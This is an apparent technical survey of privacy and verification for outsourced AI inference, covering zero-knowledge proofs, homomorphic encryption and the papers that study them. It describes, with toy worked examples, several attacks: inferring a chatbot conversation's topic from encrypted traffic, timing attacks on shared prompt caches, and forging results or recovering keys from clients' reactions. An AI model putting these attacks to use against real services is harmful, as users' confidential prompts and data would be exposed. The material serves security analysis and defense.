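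Song shows why even a tiny failure rate breaks zero knowledge. Imagine a company that uses a provider's model for its public chatbot and puts confidential instructions in front of every customer's question. An attacker knows that the instructions are either A or B. For some question, the proof never fails under A and fails once in 2^20 times, about a million, under B. The attacker asks it 2^20 times. Under A nothing happens. Under B the chance of at least one failure is

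1 − (1 − 2^−20)^(2^20) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

A single failure shows that the instructions are B. If the failure rate is lower, the attacker just has to send more requests, so any rate above zero is eventually enough. At a tenth of a cent per request, a million requests would cost about a thousand dollars.

The attack does need a failure rate that differs between A and B, and it yields an answer to one yes-or-no question at a time. It is a much slower way to read someone's data than inverting activations. But a company that advertises zero knowledge has promised that the attacker can't learn even this much. Calling the failures "outages" would not help, since an outage that begins when a proof fails carries the same information. (A client's visible rejection of an encrypted result can leak in a similar way, this time to the provider.)

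Song solves this by making the rounding tolerance in each step wide enough for all honest results. Across 392,928 pieces of computation from two small models, no honest result fell outside it. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about how the provider's software rounds, and Song found another configuration where that assumption failed. A wider tolerance also lets a dishonest provider skip parts of the attention step that barely affect the result. If the proof checked only the outputs, a provider that knew exactly which parts to skip could avoid 34% to 55% of the work on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Checking one more intermediate value lowers this to between 19% and 37%.

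### Message lengths and timing

Ordinary web encryption hides a message's content but not its length, since the encrypted version is longer only by a constant amount. Chatbots send their replies a few words at a time as the model writes them, so anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can record the size of each piece and the time between pieces.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, each many times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98%, on a scale where 100% means that every money-laundering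 conversation ranks above every unrelated one.

The researchers also project that, if one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 models. The test is too small to support that projection. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 3,900, which would mean two or three false alarms for every conversation on the topic. The ranking scores are solid evidence that the topic leaks, but the experiment does not show that a government could use the method to monitor a whole population.

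Each remedy that McDonald and Bar Or tried helped somewhat. All the figures below are for GPT-4o mini, on which the remedies worked less well than on most models.

| Remedy | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | some extra data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | a less smooth reply |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |

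OpenAI and Microsoft added random text to their messages after the researchers warned them. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defenses in only one. Their attacker uses the application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations and their traffic. A language model then writes text that resembles the recorded conversations whose traffic is closest to the victim's and that fits the victim's packet sizes. On medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation on average. The attack counts as successful if the text is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so an eavesdropper would often learn what a patient asked about without getting the exact words.

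The length of a question alone can help an eavesdropper guess what kind of question it is. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted prompts into six kinds, such as summaries, code and mathematics. A classifier identified the right kind 51.7% of the time from the request's traffic alone and 67.4% of the time from the reply's traffic, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The researchers ran the models on their own server and the classifier had only six known kinds to choose from, so an eavesdropper on a real network would probably do worse.

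If all clients share one prefix cache, a customer can learn about somebody else's prompt by sending a guess at how it begins and timing the reply. A fast first word means the text was already in the cache. One simulation assumed 5 milliseconds for stored text and 50 for new text. A proposed defense adds random delays that vary by about 20 milliseconds, but averaging 16 measurements reduces that variation to 5 milliseconds, so the difference is still easy to see. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) finds that delays of this size still leave an attacker a large advantage when the stored text is 4,096 tokens long.

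*Mirage* (2026) instead makes every reply start as late as if the text were new. It also delays the later words by the same amount, because if it held back only the first word, the next few would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. The provider still saves computation, but the client no longer gets a faster answer. A provider could also keep each client's stored text separate, which would close this channel between clients but lose the savings from shared text.

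If the prompt were encrypted so that the provider couldn't read it, length and timing would still leak information unless the client also padded every request to a standard size and the replies arrived on a schedule that didn't depend on their content. Proofs can add to these leaks because a longer text usually takes longer to prove and may need a larger proof file. Song's design uses proof files of a fixed size and requires that delivery times not depend on anything secret.

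## Can a server compute on encrypted data and prove that it did so correctly?

Homomorphic encryption hides the client's data but does not show which model the provider ran, so a client who wants both privacy and a correct answer also needs a proof. Proofs about encrypted data require far more computation than proofs about readable data.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

Suppose the client wants the layer with weights M = [[2,1],[0,3]] to process its input (5,7) without the server seeing 5 or 7. A scheme called exponential ElGamal allows this. A toy version works modulo 47, where the powers of 2 repeat every 23 steps. The client picks a secret key, 4, and publishes 2^4 = 16. To encrypt a number m, it picks a fresh random number k and computes the pair

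(2^k, 2^m · 16^k).

With k = 3, the number 5 becomes (8,36), and with k = 6, the number 7 becomes (17,21). Cryptographers call such a pair a ciphertext and the readable number a plaintext. Because k changes every time, two pixels with the same value get different ciphertexts.

The server needs 2·5 + 1·7. Multiplying two ciphertexts entry by entry adds the numbers inside them, so squaring a ciphertext doubles its number.

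1. The server squares (8,36) and gets (17,27).
2. It multiplies this by (17,21) and gets (7,3), an encryption of 17, which it sends to the client.
3. The client raises the first entry to its secret key, 7^4 = 4, and divides the second entry by the result, which gives 36.
4. The client tries powers of 2 until it finds that 36 is 2^17, and so reads 17.

For the second output, the server cubes (17,21) and gets (25,2), which the client decrypts to 21.

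The search in the last step is practical only for small numbers. Efficient methods take about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible results, so a 35-bit result takes under 200,000 steps and an 80-bit result about a trillion.

Schemes like this are additively homomorphic. The server can add hidden numbers and multiply them by numbers it knows, such as weights, but it cannot multiply two hidden numbers. These operations are enough for a layer's matrix multiplication but not for the activation function that follows.

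The scheme also gives the client no way to detect a wrong answer. Without the key, the server can double the second entry of (7,3) to get (7,6), which decrypts to 18. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) points out that this problem comes from the same property that makes homomorphic computation possible, because a server that can usefully change a ciphertext can also change it dishonestly.

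### Why proofs about ciphertexts are so long

Many proof systems first turn a computation into constraints, small equations that each contain one multiplication and that the prover's secret values must satisfy. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of constraints. Multiplying a weight by a pixel takes one constraint when the data is unencrypted.

On encrypted data the same multiplication is a long calculation. Real systems replace the numbers modulo 47 with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs (x,y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + αx + β modulo a large prime. A fixed rule adds two points to make a third. Adding w copies of a point P, called point multiplication, has the same role as raising to the power w did above. To find 13·P, the server doubles P three times to get 2P, 4P and 8P, then adds 8P + 4P + P.

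Riasi and colleagues use 128-bit multipliers, so one point multiplication involves 128 doublings and 128 additions. Each doubling takes 7 constraints and each addition takes 10. The proof also has to show that the prover split the multiplier into bits correctly. In total, one point multiplication takes 3,464 constraints.

This count applies only when the curve and the proof system use the same modulus, which they ordinarily don't. If the ciphertexts work modulo 47 and the proof modulo 101, the server's calculation in the example, 8·8 = 17, is true for the ciphertexts but false in the proof. The prover therefore has to supply the quotient, 1, and show that 64 = 1·47 + 17 and that 17 is less than 47. Each such step takes 23 constraints with the best method Riasi and colleagues found, which brings a point multiplication to 76,834 constraints.

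### vPIN: a proof for an encrypted image

Riasi and colleagues built vPIN in 2024 to prove that the server computed correctly while keeping the client's data fully private. It classifies images with a convolutional network, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values they cover and adds up the products.

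1. The provider commits to the model's weights and publishes the commitment.
2. The client turns each pixel into a whole number, encrypts it and sends the result.
3. The server applies the filter to the encrypted image and sends the encrypted output to the client.
4. The client decrypts the output, replaces negative numbers with zero, shortens the rest, encrypts everything again and sends it back.
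5. The server averages neighboring values and applies the remaining layers of weights, with another trip to the client wherever the network has an activation function.
6. The server returns the encrypted answer and a proof. The client checks the proof before decrypting the answer.

The client has to shorten the numbers because every multiplication makes them longer. The output of the first layer can have 35 bits, and if the server used it directly in the next layer, the result could exceed 80 bits, too long for the client to decrypt. The proof covers only the server's steps, since the client applies the activation functions itself.

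Riasi and colleagues avoided the mismatch of moduli by generating a custom curve whose coordinates use the same modulus as the proof system's arithmetic. This technique, called curve embedding, reduces a point multiplication from 76,834 constraints to 3,464.

They also reduce the number of point multiplications, with a version of Freivalds's check that works on ciphertexts. In the toy layer, the encrypted outputs are (7,3) and (25,2). With the random pair r = (1,10), they combine to (7,3) times (25,2)^10, which is (21,17). The weights combine to (2,31), as they did on readable data, and the encrypted inputs then give (8,36)^2 times (17,21)^31, which is also (21,17). The two results therefore match without anyone decrypting anything. The proof needs two multiplications by combined weights, instead of the four a direct proof of the layer would need. For a layer with 256 inputs and 64 outputs,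 it needs 256 instead of 16,384.

The saving is greatest for the convolution, because the same filter applies at every position and the check can merge all the positions into one. Proving a 3×3 filter took about 28 seconds whether the image was 32 or 256 pixels wide.

Riasi and colleagues tested vPIN on LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, with 61,706 weights. Generating the proof on a 48-core server took 10,699 seconds, just under three hours, and a single layer took three quarters of that time. The client's laptop verified the 2,339 KB proof in 15.9 seconds. With the custom curve but without the random combination, generating the proof would have taken ten days, and without either it would have taken 219 days. The whole-number version of the network classified 97.74% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.87% for the original.

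vPIN took about 120 times as long as zkCNN, which works on readable images, did for a network with about 240 times as many weights. The hardware differed, but not by enough to explain such a gap.

*Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) gives a simple test of whether such a scheme is worth using. The client should need less time to encrypt, verify and decrypt than to do the computation itself. vPIN fails this test by a wide margin, because LeNet needs well under a million multiplications, which a laptop can do in milliseconds. Outsourcing such a small network makes sense only if the client doesn't have the weights. But vPIN assumes an honest client and does not try to keep the model private, so it doesn't suit a provider with secret weights either. Its value is in showing that one system can provide both input privacy and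 a proof.

The proof itself could hide the weights. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) gives a zero-knowledge proof for formulas in which each term contains at most one encrypted value, multiplied by any number of the server's committed secrets. The layers that the server computes in vPIN have this form. The client would still have to help compute every activation function, and it would see the intermediate values when it did.

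pvCNN, an older design that Riasi and colleagues compare with theirs, avoids these trips by splitting the network in two. The model's developer runs the first layers on the encrypted image and makes a zero-knowledge proof for them. A third party then receives the intermediate values in decrypted form, runs the remaining layers and proves those. That party also holds the weights of the later layers, so the design only partly protects the model. For the client, the main problem is that someone sees readable activations. Fan and Wang's attacks on language models showed how much of an input these can reveal, and Riasi and colleagues warn that pvCNN's third party could infer information about the client's data.

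### Fully homomorphic encryption

To apply the activation functions itself, the server must be able to multiply encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication, so the server can compute any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate most activation functions. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, credit Craig Gentry with the first fully homomorphic scheme, from 2009.

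A toy scheme with whole numbers shows how this works and why it is slow. The client's secret key is 1001. To encrypt a digit, the client adds a random multiple of 10, called the noise, and a random multiple of 1001. The digit 3 might become 3 + 20 + 5·1001 = 5,028, and the digit 2 might become 2 + 10 + 8·1001 = 8,020. To decrypt, the client takes the remainder after dividing by 1001 and reads its last digit.

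- The sum of the ciphertexts is 13,048. The remainder is 35, so the client reads 5, which is 3 + 2.
- The product is 40,324,560. The remainder is 276, so the client reads 6, which is 3·2.

The two ciphertexts had remainders of 23 and 12, and their product already has a remainder of 276. If the server multiplies by 8,020 again, the remainder should be 276·12 = 3,312. This is larger than 1001, so the client gets 309 instead and reads its last digit, 9. The correct last digit is 2, because 3·2·2 = 12. Too many multiplications in a row therefore make the answer wrong.

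Gentry's solution is called bootstrapping. The client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same number with less noise, without the server seeing the number or the key. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation, and a deep network needs it many times. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) notes that bootstrapping also assumes that an encryption of a key under itself is safe to publish.

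Practical schemes use polynomials with a thousand or more coefficients instead of single whole numbers. One ciphertext then holds many numbers in separate slots, and the server can process all the slots with one operation. Most recent work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS. Its results are approximate, but neural networks usually tolerate small errors.

### What an encrypted answer costs

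*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveys 20 CKKS-based systems that run whole language models on encrypted text with little or no help from the client. The largest models have 8 billion weights. This is fast progress, since earlier surveys had concluded that fully homomorphic encryption could not feasibly handle the activation functions of modern models. But encrypted inference is still roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. A reply that normally takes one second would take nearly three hours, and if the price rose in proportion, a request that costs a tenth of a cent would cost about ten dollars.

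Most of the systems also change the model. Only about a fifth keep the whole prompt encrypted and run a standard model without retraining it or replacing some of its parts. Al Badawi and colleagues tested models ranging from a tiny one to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and found that an otherwise unmodified model keeps most of its accuracy when polynomials replace its activation functions. Their own open-source system, POLARIS, so far runs only two very small models.

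In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), the client splits its prompt into tokens, looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, and encrypts these lists. The server, which holds the unencrypted weights, does everything else. The client needs the lookup table, which is part of the model. This is fine for an open-weight model like Llama, but a provider with secret weights would have to reveal part of them.

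*Static Bootstrap Placement* describes a design in which the client can go offline after sending its prompt and collect the encrypted reply later, so the server must choose each token under encryption without learning which one it chose. The model's dimensions, the prompt's length and the number of tokens to generate determine the sequence of operations before the run starts. The server's running time therefore cannot depend on the text's content, which prevents one of the timing leaks described in the previous section. However, the client must choose the reply's length in advance, because the server cannot see where the text ends.

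Secure multi-party computation, which splits the work among several parties, is the main alternative to fully homomorphic encryption. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) favors fully homomorphic encryption because multi-party systems exchange many messages with the client and rely on the parties not to collude.

*Static Bootstrap Placement* and the Llama 3 implementation both assume a semi-honest server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. Under that assumption, the client needs no proof that the server computed correctly. The client needs one if the provider might run a smaller model to save money, which would be far more tempting at ten dollars a request than at a tenth of a cent. The client should also check which model the proof covers, because a proof for a modified version of Llama 3 gives little assurance about the original.

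### Proving each operation on the ciphertexts

A server can prove that it performed every ciphertext operation correctly, as in vPIN. Viand and colleagues found that adding a general zero-knowledge proof system to any fully homomorphic scheme is enough for strong security, even against a server that deviates from the protocol. Anyone can check such a proof without a secret key, because the proof concerns only ciphertexts.

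The work involved is enormous because every multiplication of hidden numbers becomes several multiplications of long polynomials, followed by steps that shrink the ciphertext and reduce its noise. These steps include rounding, which is awkward to prove because, like an activation function, it is not a sum of products. Bootstrapping adds more work. In *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding*, Deo and Tremblay Thibault (2026) constructed a proof for bootstrapping alone that is smaller than earlier proofs but takes much more time to make and to check.

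A second difficulty is that most proof systems work with plain numbers modulo a prime and ciphertexts consist of polynomials. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues handle this by evaluating the polynomials at a random point. Suppose the scheme treats X² as −1, so that (1 + 2X)(3 + X) equals 1 + 7X. The server adds the multiple of X² + 1 that it dropped:

(1 + 2X)(3 + X) = 1 + 7X + 2·(X² + 1).

The verifier picks a random value, such as X = 4, and checks that 9·7 = 63 and 1 + 28 + 2·17 = 63. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false claim almost always fails this check, as in the sum-check protocol. The check reduces a statement about a thousand coefficients to one about single numbers, which sum-check can prove efficiently.

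Tremblay Thibault and colleagues apply this only to multiplying a public matrix by an encrypted vector. In their tests, the server took between 0.5 and 102 seconds to make the proof, depending on the size of the matrix. Above a certain size, the client did less work in total than the multiplication itself would have taken. vPIN does not achieve this saving, and theirs holds even against a server that may cheat in any way. It is the strongest result so far for proofs over ciphertexts. But a language model alternates matrix multiplications with other steps, which the client would have to do in the simplest design.

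### Hiding test values among the data

*VERITAS* (2024) is a software library that uses a method requiring much less computation. The client hides a few calculations whose answers it already knows among the real data, then uses them to check the server's work.

Suppose the server should compute x² + 1 and the client wants the answer for 5. The client encrypts (5,4,5,9) in the four slots of one ciphertext. The second and fourth slots hold test values whose answers, 17 and 82, the client computed in advance. The server can't tell which slots are which, and an honest run returns an encryption of (26,17,26,82). The client checks that the two copies of its answer agree and that the test answers are correct. To change the answer undetected, the server must change both copies and leave both tests alone, and guessing the right two slots out of four succeeds one time in six. With 64 slots, half of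 them tests, the chance is less than one in a quintillion.

*Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that the method adds little work in some cases but increases it by up to a two-digit factor in others. The paper also describes attacks that break the method by forging results. Under fully homomorphic encryption, these forged results pass the client's check every time.

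Such an attack is possible in the four-slot example because the client's secret protects only against guessing, and the server can cheat without guessing. It can compute any function of a ciphertext, including a comparison between its slots. It compares each slot with the others and produces an encrypted 1 wherever a value occurs more than once and an encrypted 0 elsewhere. The result is (1,0,1,0), although the server cannot read it. The server multiplies this pattern by 10 and adds it to the honest result, which gives (36,17,36,82). The client accepts 36 as the answer because both copies agree and both tests are right.

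VERITAS can also encode the data by storing each number in a polynomial that the client checks at a secret point, but the same cryptanalysis breaks this encoding. The attacks use comparisons under encryption, which take many multiplications, so they need a scheme that permits long computations. Merbaum and colleagues therefore describe the break as applying to the fully homomorphic setting, which encrypted language models need. A repaired version offers only weak protection, so a client should not rely on this approach for now.

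### Making the proof under encryption

The server can also run the proving algorithm under encryption. The proof then covers the original calculation, 2·5 + 1·7 = 17, rather than the ciphertext arithmetic.

The earlier sum-check example also works on encrypted inputs. The server had to send the curve q(t) = 10 − t − 2t². If the inputs are x₁ and x₂ and the weights are 2 and 1, the coefficients are 2x₁, 2x₂ − 3x₁ and x₁ − x₂. These are all sums of inputs multiplied by known numbers, so the server can compute them from the encrypted inputs without learning the results. The client decrypts 10, −1 and −2 and carries out the same checks as before. An additively homomorphic scheme is enough here, but activation functions and other steps that multiply hidden values need a fully homomorphic one.

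Only the client can check such a proof, because the proof is encrypted and only the client has the key. An auditor would need the same key, which also decrypts the client's data. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues say this approach is faster than proving the ciphertext operations but protects the client's privacy no better than encryption without a proof. The client's privacy therefore still depends on the server not using the client's reactions to bad results to learn private information.

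*Blind zkSNARKs for Private Proof Delegation and Verifiable Computation over Encrypted Data* (Gama, Heydari Beni and colleagues, 2024) also uses the method to outsource the making of proofs. The loan applicant from an earlier section could send encrypted bank records to a rented server, which would make the proof without reading them. For a proof with about a million constraints, the server took about 20 minutes, and the client's work fell from ten minutes to seconds.

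Later systems are faster or handle much larger computations. In *Lasagne*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core to prove that a calculation with about a million additions and multiplications was done correctly. By their figures, two earlier systems take 2.27 and 9.26 hours for a calculation of the same size. They also applied Lasagne to face recognition on encrypted images.

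*Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger calculations, with 2^34 steps, or about 17 billion. A model with 8 billion weights needs about that many to multiply one token's values by its weights, although the tests did not use a language model. Laminate uses the GKR protocol, so the server doesn't have to commit to the intermediate values under encryption. The client does much less work than if it ran the calculation itself, which Peshawaria and colleagues present as the main advance over earlier systems.

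| System | What the server proves | Time to make the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| vPIN | An image network with 61,706 weights | 10,699 seconds on 48 cores | 2.3 MB |
| Scheme of Tremblay Thibault and colleagues | One matrix multiplication | 0.6 to 102 seconds | 0.18 to 0.25 MB |
| Lasagne | About a million steps | 6 to 12 minutes on one core | 30 MB |
| Laminate | About 17 billion steps | 21 to 33 times the encrypted calculation alone | 52 to 54 MB |

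A second version of Laminate takes only 10 to 14 times as long as the encrypted calculation but has larger proofs. These designs are also new enough that serious mistakes still turn up. Earlier versions of Laminate had a flaw in how they packed the proof's messages together, and in May 2026 Peshawaria and colleagues published an attack that exploited it. Fixing the flaw made the proofs larger.

If Laminate's factor applied to an encrypted language model, the ten-dollar request would cost between $210 and $330. This estimate is rough because Laminate and Lasagne are both built for exact encryption schemes, while the language-model systems use CKKS. An exact scheme has one correct result for each computation, so a proof can show that the server returned exactly that result. A CKKS result contains a small error even when the server is honest, and *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, an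 online summary of Viand and colleagues' work, says that correctness is harder to guarantee for such schemes. A proof would need to allow some margin of error, as Song's does for ordinary rounding, and a dishonest server could use that margin to skip work.

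## Does encryption still protect the input if the server cheats?

Standard encryption security assumes that the server sees ciphertexts but never learns what the client reads after decrypting them. In practice, clients react to what they read, and a server that alters the results can learn about the input from those reactions. A proof that the server computed the result correctly prevents this if the client checks it before decrypting, so verification can help keep the input private.

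### What a complaint reveals

Suppose a hospital sends encrypted patient records to a model that returns an encrypted 0 or 1, where 1 means the patient needs another scan. One bit of each record shows whether the patient has diabetes. The hospital uses the whole-number scheme from the previous section, so it decrypts by dividing by its key, 1001, and reading the last digit of the remainder.

This patient has diabetes, and the encrypted bit is 1 + 20 + 6·1001 = 6,027. The honest result is 4,035, which leaves 31, so the hospital should read 1. Instead, the server adds five times the encrypted bit and returns

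4,035 + 5·6,027 = 34,170.

This leaves 136, and the hospital reads 6, which is not a possible answer. For a patient without diabetes, the encrypted bit might have been 5,015. The server would then have returned 29,110, which leaves 81, and the hospital would have read 1, the correct answer.

The server can't read either result, but it can watch what the hospital does next. If the hospital complains or sends the record again, the server learns that the patient has diabetes; if it carries on as usual, the server learns that the patient doesn't.

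Each reaction gives the server the answer to one yes-or-no question of its choice. Under fully homomorphic encryption, the server can compute any function of the record, including the model's diagnosis, and attach the output to the result in the same way. A single reaction could therefore reveal what the hospital most wanted to hide.

### Recovering the secret key

By observing several of the client's reactions, the server can find the key and decrypt everything the client has sent under it. In the toy scheme, any multiple of 10 smaller than the key decrypts to 0. The server returns 1,000 as a result, and the hospital reads 0 and carries on. The server then returns 1,010, which decrypts to 9, and the hospital complains. The key must therefore lie between 1,001 and 1,009. A server that knew only that the key was below 10,240 could narrow it to nine candidates with ten results, by halving the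 range each time. Of these nine, only 1,001 decrypts the ciphertext 6,027 to 0 or 1, so it must be the key.

Real schemes have similar weaknesses. Canetti, Raghuraman and colleagues warn in *Chosen-Ciphertext Secure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that a server can return a malformed ciphertext that decrypts to the secret key. Viand and colleagues give an example from an early scheme, in which a ciphertext is a pair and decryption multiplies the second part by the key and adds the first. The pair (0,1) therefore decrypts to the key. A client could easily spot that pair, but the server could instead return the encrypted copy of the key that it holds for bootstrapping, which can look like any other ciphertext.

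These shortcuts work only if the server sees the decrypted value, which is rare. Attacks in which the server only needs to see that decryption failed are more realistic, and Viand and colleagues report practical key-recovery attacks on all the major fully homomorphic schemes. The server makes the noise in a result overflow, then learns of the failure when the client asks for another run or ends the exchange. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) therefore describes all state-of-the-art schemes as insecure against a malicious server in the ordinary client-server setting.

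### Checking before decrypting

Suppose the hospital also requires a proof that the returned ciphertext is the agreed model's output on the ciphertexts it sent. The server can't prove this for 34,170 or 29,110, because the honest output was 4,035. The hospital therefore rejects the result without decrypting it, whether or not the patient has diabetes. The server learns nothing from the rejection, because checking a proof about ciphertexts doesn't require the secret key and the server could have done it itself.

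A hospital that decrypts the result, reads 6 and complains before checking the proof still reveals the bit.

Two of the methods from the previous section that take less computation don't allow the safe order. When the client hides test values among its data, it has to decrypt the result to check the tests. In the earlier example, the client encrypted (5,4,5,9) and an honest run returned (26,17,26,82). A cheating server can count, under encryption, how many slots hold a 5 and add the count to every slot. The result becomes (28,19,28,84), both tests fail, and the client rejects it. If the client's number had been 6, the count would have been 0 and the client would have accepted. The server can therefore tell from the client's decision whether the number was 5, unless one of the test values was also 5.

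The other method computes the proof under encryption, as Lasagne and Laminate do, so the client has to decrypt the proof too. In the sum-check example, a server that adds an encrypted input bit to a coefficient of q produces a proof that fails only if the bit is 1. Proofs about the ciphertexts take far more computation, but they are the better choice if the client thinks the server might cheat and the client can't hide how it reacts to a failed proof.

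### Valid proofs of harmful computations

A proof shows that the server followed the agreed formula, but the provider usually supplies the weights in that formula. Viand and colleagues point out that a layer often computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A malicious provider can set the weights to zero and choose the constant, so it decides exactly what the client decrypts and still has a valid proof.

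A server can also cheat with oversized weights. In the toy scheme, the encrypted bit 6,027 leaves a remainder of 21. Multiplying by a weight of 60 turns that into 1,260, which is larger than the key, so the result decrypts to garbage. The other patient's bit, 5,015, leaves a remainder of 10, which becomes 600 and still decrypts correctly. Whether the client sees garbage therefore depends on the hidden bit and its noise, even though the server did the multiplication correctly.

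As a remedy, Viand and colleagues propose that the proof also show that the weights lie in a range where every result decrypts properly. With an open-weight model, the client can check this itself. A provider with secret weights would have to prove that its committed weights lie in that range.

According to Walter in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?*, Viand and colleagues were mistaken in believing that their construction met a strong security standard. Under that standard, data must stay private even if the server could have ciphertexts of its own making decrypted before receiving that data. Walter credits Mark Manulis and Jérôme Nguyen with finding the mistake. An attacker can tamper with the input ciphertexts, run the agreed computation on them and prove that it did so correctly.

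A client can prevent this by keeping the ciphertexts it sent and checking the proof against them. Walter, a cryptographer at Zama, calls the resulting guarantee semi-active security. It requires the client to do all the encrypting with its own secret key and to know which function the server should compute. A hospital that encrypts its own records meets these conditions, but a service in which many patients encrypt data under one public key does not. Semi-active security so far covers only exact encryption schemes, so encrypted language models that use CKKS, an approximate scheme, can't yet rely on it.

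### Sharing results from an honest server

Approximate schemes can reveal the key even when the server follows the protocol. In the previous section's toy scheme, an honest sum, 13,048, and product, 40,324,560, left remainders of 35 and 276, and the client kept only the last digits. An approximate scheme doesn't separate the noise from the answer, so its client would in effect publish 35 and 276. Anyone who also had the ciphertexts could subtract these remainders from them to get 13,013 and 40,324,284. Both are multiples of the key, and the largest number that divides both is the key itself, 1001.

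The attack on CKKS solves equations for the much longer key. Li and Micciancio tested it on the main open-source libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib, in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021). They had each library compute averages, variances and two functions common in machine learning, and recovered the key within seconds from the inputs, the ciphertexts and the decrypted results. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and CKKS met the usual definition of security, so they blame the definition.

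The attack requires someone to see decrypted results. Li and Micciancio describe a plausible case in which several hospitals store encrypted records with a cloud service and an investigator receives statistics about them. The answer to one legitimate query could expose every hospital's records. A proof of correct computation doesn't prevent this, because the attack works even when the server computes correctly.

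Li, Micciancio and colleagues, in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, repair such schemes by adding carefully chosen random noise to results before anyone else sees them. The noise makes the results less accurate. Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, works on reducing the amount needed.

This attack doesn't threaten a client that keeps its results private. Publishing only the words of a chatbot's reply should also be safe if rounding always gives the same words as an exact calculation. Li and Micciancio show that for exact schemes, shared results give an attacker no extra information, because anyone who knows the inputs and the function can compute the results anyway.

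### Which guarantee to ask for

Cryptographers define security by what an attacker may see or request while trying to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. Goldwasser and Micali proposed the basic definition in 1984, long before fully homomorphic encryption existed. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (Manulis and Nguyen, 2024) gives the strongest definition in the table, which requires a link between every result and the original input ciphertexts.

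| Security notion | What the attacker gets besides ciphertexts | How to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive security (IND-CPA) | Nothing | Ordinary homomorphic encryption |
| Passive security with shared results (IND-CPA-D), from Li and Micciancio | Decrypted results of honest computations | An exact scheme, or an approximate one with added noise |
| Semi-active security (IND-SA), from Walter | Decryptions of altered results, if it names the inputs and function they supposedly came from | An exact scheme with a proof that the client checks before decrypting |
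| Security against "lunchtime attacks" (IND-CCA1) | Decryptions of any ciphertext, but only before the target data arrives | Special schemes, such as those of Canetti and colleagues |
| Verified chosen-ciphertext security (vCCA), from Manulis and Nguyen (2024), in *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* | Decryptions at any time, except of results that would directly give away the target | Proofs about the computation and about every input ciphertext |

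The lunchtime attack is named after an attacker who uses the decryption machine while its owner is out. No homomorphic scheme can resist an attacker who can have any other ciphertext decrypted after receiving the target, because the attacker could add an encrypted 1 to the target, ask for the decryption of the result and subtract 1.

Semi-active security is probably the right aim for a hospital that encrypts its own data. Walter notes that the stronger notion of Manulis and Nguyen requires the server to check the input ciphertexts inside its own proof, and that most practical proof systems are not of the type this notion needs.

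### vPIN decrypts before it verifies

In the vPIN system of Riasi and colleagues, the server makes a proof about ciphertexts, and the client correctly verifies it before decrypting the final answer. But the client applies the activation functions itself, so it also decrypts values throughout the run. It has no proof to check when it decrypts these values, because the server makes the proof only after the last layer.

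The formal privacy guarantee doesn't cover a malicious server, even though vPIN's threat model allows one. In the definition that Riasi and colleagues use, the server runs the agreed computation, and the attacker then receives the public key, the encrypted data and the encrypted result. The attacker can't alter anything along the way and doesn't learn whether the client accepted or rejected the result.

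An attack would not need fully homomorphic encryption. vPIN's client decrypts by searching for a number, which works only up to about 35 bits. Riasi and colleagues argue that the client can always decrypt because the server works with numbers in this range, but this is true only of an honest server. A dishonest one could multiply an encrypted pixel by 2^40 and add the result to a value that it sends the client. If the pixel is 0, the value doesn't change. Otherwise the search fails, and if the client then stops or starts again, the server learns that the pixel wasn't 0. By first adding up many encrypted pixels, the server could test whether a whole region of an image is blank.

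Even a successful search could leak information. The usual version of the search that vPIN uses stops when it finds the number, and larger numbers take longer to find, so the client's response time might reveal roughly how large a hidden value was.

The server could instead prove each layer before the client decrypts its output. In the LeNet test, the proving times for the separate layers add up to the total, so this would take little extra computation. But the client would have to stay online for almost three hours, whereas now it can finish its part before the server starts the proof.

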